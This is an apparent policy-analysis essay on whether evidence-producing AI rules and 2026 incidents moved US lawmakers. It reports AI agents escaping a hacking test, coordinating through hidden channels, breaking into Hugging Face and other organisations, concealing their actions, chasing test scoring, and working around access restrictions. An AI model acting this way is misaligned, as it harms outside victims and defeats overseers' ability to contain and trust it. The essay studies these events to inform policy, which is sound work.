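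The numbers from the start of this section show why this could work. Suppose Pell puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 2 percent, which is too low to justify the $50 billion pause. A $100 million testing programme could establish for certain whether the disaster was coming. There is a 2 percent chance that the tests would show it was, in which case the pause would be worth $950 billion after its cost. So the programme is worth about $19 billion on average, far more than it costs, even though the pause itself isn't yet worthwhile.

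However, this depends on how good the tests are. If they caught only 10 percent of real dangers and raised a false alarm in 4 percent of safe cases, an alarm would raise Pell's estimate from 2 percent to just under 5 percent. She still wouldn't support the pause, so the tests would have been a waste of money. Rules that produce evidence are worth much less if researchers can't make the evidence reliable.

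Companies may also avoid looking for evidence that could hurt them. Casper and colleagues point to legal advice that warns employees against writing down dangers, because a lawyer could later use the documents in court. Bourgon warned the Senate that if companies have to report test results but don't have to run tests, they have a reason not to run them. A process rule therefore needs to require the testing as well as the report.

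Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering large models with the government "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is plausible for registration, but less obviously true of all 15 policies together. Companies may also worry that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that informing their decisions is the purpose of gathering evidence.

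Bommasani and colleagues' California report also recommends policies that generate evidence, so the two camps are closer than they sound. They still differ on what to do about a danger that could become irreversible before the evidence arrives. They could narrow that difference by agreeing in advance which result would trigger which rule. A sceptic who expects no model to pass a certain danger threshold gives up little by promising to support restrictions if one does. But the two sides would have to define the threshold precisely and choose someone they both trust to decide whether a model has crossed it.

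## Whether real incidents persuade where arguments did not

Before the summer of 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI had to rely on laboratory tests, forecasts and comparisons with other industries. That summer, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into the computers of real organisations. This gave sceptics some of the evidence they had asked for and gave legislators an event to respond to. Members of Congress made more proposals and spoke more about the issue over the following months, but the incidents weren't the only possible reason.

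### What a focusing event needs

A focusing event, as political scientists use the term, is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who in the 1990s studied American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined it more strictly. In his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn about it at roughly the same time, which makes it harder for officials or companies to settle the matter quietly.

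Attention often doesn't lead to a law. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a law becomes possible when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable remedy ready, and politicians want to act. He called this a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly.

Congress had been arguing for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989. It had bills ready and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook school in 2012, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. The shooting drew wide sympathy, but the bill had powerful opponents. Congress passed a narrower gun law in 2022, after another school shooting. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, cites that law as an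 example of how the two parties now cooperate most often in crises.

An accident can also change the rules without killing anyone. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. It could do this because it already had authority over reactors. The United States has no such agency for AI, as a campaigner at Public Citizen complained in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*, so an AI incident has to persuade legislators first.

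People mostly remember the events that led to something, so these examples can suggest what helps an event produce a law, but not how often events produce laws.

### The breach and the later disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face. The testing organisation METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to conceal what they had done, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

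On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, six research groups said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

The breach only partly meets Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could happen. But the direct victim was a technology company that few voters had heard of, the details came out over two months, and television had no images comparable to a beach covered in oil.

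Geoffrey Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl". The comparison overstates the damage, since Chernobyl killed people and emptied a city, but it works as a warning about what could come next. AI executives also seem to think the event that changes politics is still to come. They reportedly expect a much larger incident, possibly within six to twelve months, and most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. According to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'*, they are planning for a "public and political revolt" afterwards.

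### The Senate briefing of 16 September

Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a private one-hour briefing with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the breach. No AI company was due to speak. House members also came, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to NBC reporting relayed by HuffPost Greece (2026). Nobody testified under oath or kept an official record, so all we know is what people told reporters afterwards.

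Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to put safeguards in place. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress was in the last minutes to gain real control over AI agents. Kennedy said the danger was AI turning from a tool into an independent species. Representative Ted Lieu called what had happened a crazy science-fiction scenario, and Sanders saw growing urgency among members, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*.

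These reactions are poor evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind. Sanders, Lieu and Kennedy already had bills, and Everett and Gold (2026) had reported before dawn that day, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that Kennedy would try to pass his. The low Republican turnout is also hard to interpret, because some Republicans may have thought the danger was imaginary, while others may just have avoided an event hosted by a senator who wants to pause AI development.

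Sanders had made much the same case in April, before the breach, at a public panel that also included Tegmark. He complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026). By September he could invite an investigator to explain a real incident. But he had also added a Nobel laureate and changed the format, so comparing the two events can't isolate the effect of the breach.

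Later that day on the Senate floor, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The bill would require companies to build a "kill switch" into advanced AI models and leave the companies in charge of using it. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

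Paul put the burden of proof on those who wanted a rule, and the breach didn't convince him that one was needed. He didn't deny the danger, at least in the remarks that A News reports. Paul was only one senator, but Kennedy thought others shared his view, telling Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI. John Thune, the Republican leader, said there was no urgency and accused Democrats of politicising the issue, according to the conservative site RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). He pointed to a bill that had passed a Senate committee in 2024 and said Democrats were holding it up.

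### The White House and the House leadership

President Trump explained his opposition to regulation in a post on 14 September, Solender reports. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and that AI and data centres would be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and didn't mention the Hugging Face breach.

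Someone could accept everything Trump wrote about China and growth and still want safer tests, since a break-in at an American company doesn't help the United States compete. But Trump's argument is mostly about the costs of regulation, and the break-in didn't reduce them. An incident is likely to have less effect on people who object to the proposed remedy than on people who doubt the danger.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also warned that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess without acting. On 29 September, he joined Trump and AI executives at the White House, where he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord that day on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is at least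 a small response from a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, though he may have been responding to political pressure rather than to the incidents.

### The caucus and the bills

On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They said in their press release that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks". Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers seven Republicans a notable number because the White House opposes regulation. However, the whole caucus is about 6 percent of the House, and one of its Republicans, co-chair Nathaniel Moran, had already sponsored a kill-switch bill with Lieu.

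The founders drew several lessons from the incidents. Their press release lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security, and an accompanying one-page summary says that AI tools let less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had written in September that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's cyber infrastructure. A member who fears for power grids and bank accounts can support safety rules without believing that AI could kill everyone. The breach is direct evidence of the danger to grids and accounts, but only indirect evidence that AI could kill everyone.

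Some of the bills discussed after the breach were introduced before it, so it can't have prompted them. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to set up a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, a month before the breach. The act would require incident reports and audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

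Other proposals address the breach more directly. Two bills would let victims sue the operators or developers of agents that hack them, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency set security standards for organisations that use agents. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which describes these bills in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the recent breaches to make Congress focus on cybersecurity. The bills deal with the kind of damage done in July, much as the Oil Pollution Act dealt with oil spills.

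By mid-November none of these proposals had become law. Legislators agreed that something had gone wrong but not on a remedy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had championed the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in place and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jacobson and colleagues saw the same pattern in state legislatures.

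Conditions for legislation were better when a scandal hit Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. In late October and November, the press reported on its chief executive's ties to a former executive at a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Congress already had several bills to limit chip exports, and members could attach them to the annual defence bill. Within about a month, Johnson and the House Democratic leader supported attaching them. This suggests that Republican leaders would regulate AI companies when the danger was a familiar rival like China. It doesn't prove that the scandal was enough to get a law passed, because Congress was still only considering the bills on 2 December, according to NPR's *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO's closed-door questioning. And, remembering Warren Buffett* (2026).

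### How technical audiences read the breach

The independent reports gave researchers more of the kind of evidence they had asked for in earlier studies. METR's report described a real event and included counts, and the agents' behaviour surprised the company that ran the test. But the test was meant to measure hacking, so researchers still had to ask how much of the behaviour came from the instructions.

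Sceptics say the breach shows poor engineering, not a general danger. In their view, which is close to Klonick's, OpenAI told agents to hack, failed to contain them, and then marvelled at the result. Anthropic's disclosure gives this view some support, because Anthropic's tests were misconfigured too.

Poor engineering explains how the agents got the opportunity better than it explains why they took it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control requires ability, a tendency to use it, and opportunity. Someone hired to test the locks on one building who breaks into the building next door has exceeded their instructions, even if nobody put up a fence. METR found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. That looks like a system pursuing its assigned goal by means its makers hadn't approved, which is close to what people worried about misalignment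 had predicted.

However, about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack. A researcher would want to know whether those agents refused, never got the messages or were busy with something else, because the reason would affect how to prevent another attack.

Anthropic has also described less dramatic cases, from both tests and its own internal use of Claude, in which the model sometimes worked around restrictions to reach data. These cases count against the sceptical reading because badly built tests can't explain the ones from internal use. But they also did far less harm, and a sceptic could fairly call them ordinary software faults.

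Safety engineers aren't reassured to hear that "it was only poor engineering", since most industrial accidents have causes like that. They want the builder to show that the system is contained, and in July OpenAI couldn't. This is a reason to demand better evidence from AI companies, whatever one thinks about extinction risk.

People can also draw different conclusions from the breach because they expected tests to fail at different rates. Suppose Ruth Pell, the invented senator, and an engineer both think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that if it will, a breach like July's was 60 percent likely this year. Pell had assumed that companies sealed their tests, so she puts the chance of a breach if AI will not cause a catastrophe at 6 percent. The engineer has seen many supposedly isolated systems leak and puts it at 30 percent. After the breach, Pell should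 raise her estimate of catastrophe to about 34 percent and the engineer to about 10 percent. The engineer's estimate rises less because he thought a breach was fairly likely even without the danger, though one of them may be wrong about how often tests fail.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, used the breach as a starting point in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that the swarm numbered about a thousand, and that companies which automated AI research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) puts the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. The incident advances his argument but doesn't settle it, because a sceptical researcher could accept every fact about the breach and still reject the forecast.

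More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which makes it hard to claim that only a few unusual insiders were worried. But many AI researchers had already put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more in 2023, so the signatures may reflect a greater willingness to speak publicly rather than a change of belief. Anthropic's Dario Amodei used nearly the same words in the title of a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so some signatories were probably not defying their employer. We also can't infer from the letter what employees who didn't sign believed. If the companies had 20,000 employees in total, 1,100 signatories would be 5.5 percent of them.

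### What the dates can rule out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Sanders holds a public panel on AI and extinction |
| June | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act |
| July | OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses its own incidents |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | The press reports Sanders's plan for a briefing |
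| 15 September | The press reports Hawley and Blumenthal's demand for a vote |
| 16 September | The briefing takes place; Paul blocks Kennedy's bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 9 November | The Senate advances a bill on permits and data centres |
| 19 November | House members launch the AI safety caucus |

Much of the reaction in Congress came in the week after Coxon's resignation, about seven weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. If the breach alone had moved Congress, we would expect most of the reaction in July and August. Solender links several new bipartisan efforts to the insiders' warnings and says those warnings "breathed new life" into older bills. But a delayed reaction to the breach would look much the same, since Congress was in recess for much of August and METR's report came out only two weeks before the resignation.

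Even the organisers' words don't always make clear which event they were responding to. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders's invitation pointed to Coxon's post and promised a discussion of "this recent incident". Stan takes this to mean the breach, but it could also mean the resignation. Sanders probably cared about both, since he invited one of the breach's investigators.

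The two causes may also have reinforced each other. Coxon's warning would have been easier to dismiss in a year without rogue agents, and the breach might have remained a technical story if insiders hadn't said it was part of something larger. If the breach also encouraged some insiders to speak, treating their warnings as a separate cause would understate the breach's effect.

The warnings had consequences outside Washington too. On 5 October, the New York City Council questioned representatives of four AI companies under oath. The Speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a cataclysm, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). Menin said that three of the companies agreed to appear only after the council threatened subpoenas. The hearing included Coxon and followed a month of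 public argument about the warnings, so here too we can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents.

### Jobs, electricity bills and the election

The caucus is even harder to attribute to the breach, because its members launched it 16 days after an election in which AI had been a major issue. Their press release cited polling showing that more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and that 43 percent trusted neither party to handle it.

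In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Most of these voters probably weren't thinking of Hawley and Blumenthal's rogue agents. Seventy-six percent opposed a new data centre in their community, and voters backed restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, as Hickok and Rotenberg report. A Republican strategist who now leads an AI safety group said that data centres represent voters' fears of losing their jobs and paying more for energy. Nazzaro and Frazin add in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher among their concerns.

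AI itself mattered to many of these voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre nearby. But "harm" could mean unemployment, fake videos or extinction, so a politician would be guessing if they read the result either as a demand for action on loss of control or as a concern only about electricity.

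Public concern was also high before the breach. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, with most of the rise coming soon after ChatGPT's release. The share was 52 percent again in June 2026. In another survey that month, nearly 80 percent of Americans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. Similar poll results after the breach would therefore be no evidence that the breach had changed public opinion.

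The election explains the Senate vote on 9 November better than the breach does. Senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, while no bill about rogue agents had got that far. The bill dates from September, so the election can't have inspired it, but senators who had just watched voters reject data centres had an obvious reason to support it.

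The election may still matter more for AI safety laws than any incident. Democrats, who generally favour stronger regulation, won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They could pass a bill in the House next year without persuading any sceptics, but they would need 60 votes for most bills in the Senate and would face a president who opposes regulation. If a law does pass, people will probably credit the breach, although the new majority would be a simpler explanation.

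Democrats may also disagree about how to proceed, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they think AI is. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own areas of responsibility. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, to remain Democratic leader.

### Data that could isolate the effect of incidents

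Amram's November count of statements by members of Congress came after the breach, the resignation and the election, so its total doesn't show which of them prompted the statements. Researchers could start by sorting the statements by week and by subject, keeping loss of control separate from jobs and electricity. A rise between late July and 7 September would point to the incidents, and one that began on 8 September would point to the insiders. Press releases and social media posts would be more useful than speeches because members keep publishing them during a recess.

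Members of the British Parliament can be compared with members of Congress because they learned of the same breaches and warnings but had no election in November. If statements about loss of control kept rising in Congress after 3 November but levelled off in Parliament, the American election would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since ControlAI was lobbying British members throughout.

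A survey experiment could give legislators or researchers a short account of the breach, Coxon's warning or data centres' electricity use, then ask them about the risk of losing control of AI. Almost all of them have already heard these stories, so the experiment would mostly show which reminders affect their answers, rather than how they respond to new information.

The best evidence would come from a survey already running when the next incident happens. Researchers could question people on randomly chosen days over several months and compare those who answered just before the incident with those who answered just after. With 1,000 machine-learning researchers and an incident halfway through, they could reliably detect a jump of about 9 percentage points in the share who were seriously worried. The jump would have to be about 25 points if they surveyed only 129 legislative offices, the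 number that answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey. They would also need to repeat the questions months later, because the alarm that prompts a law usually fades before the law passes.
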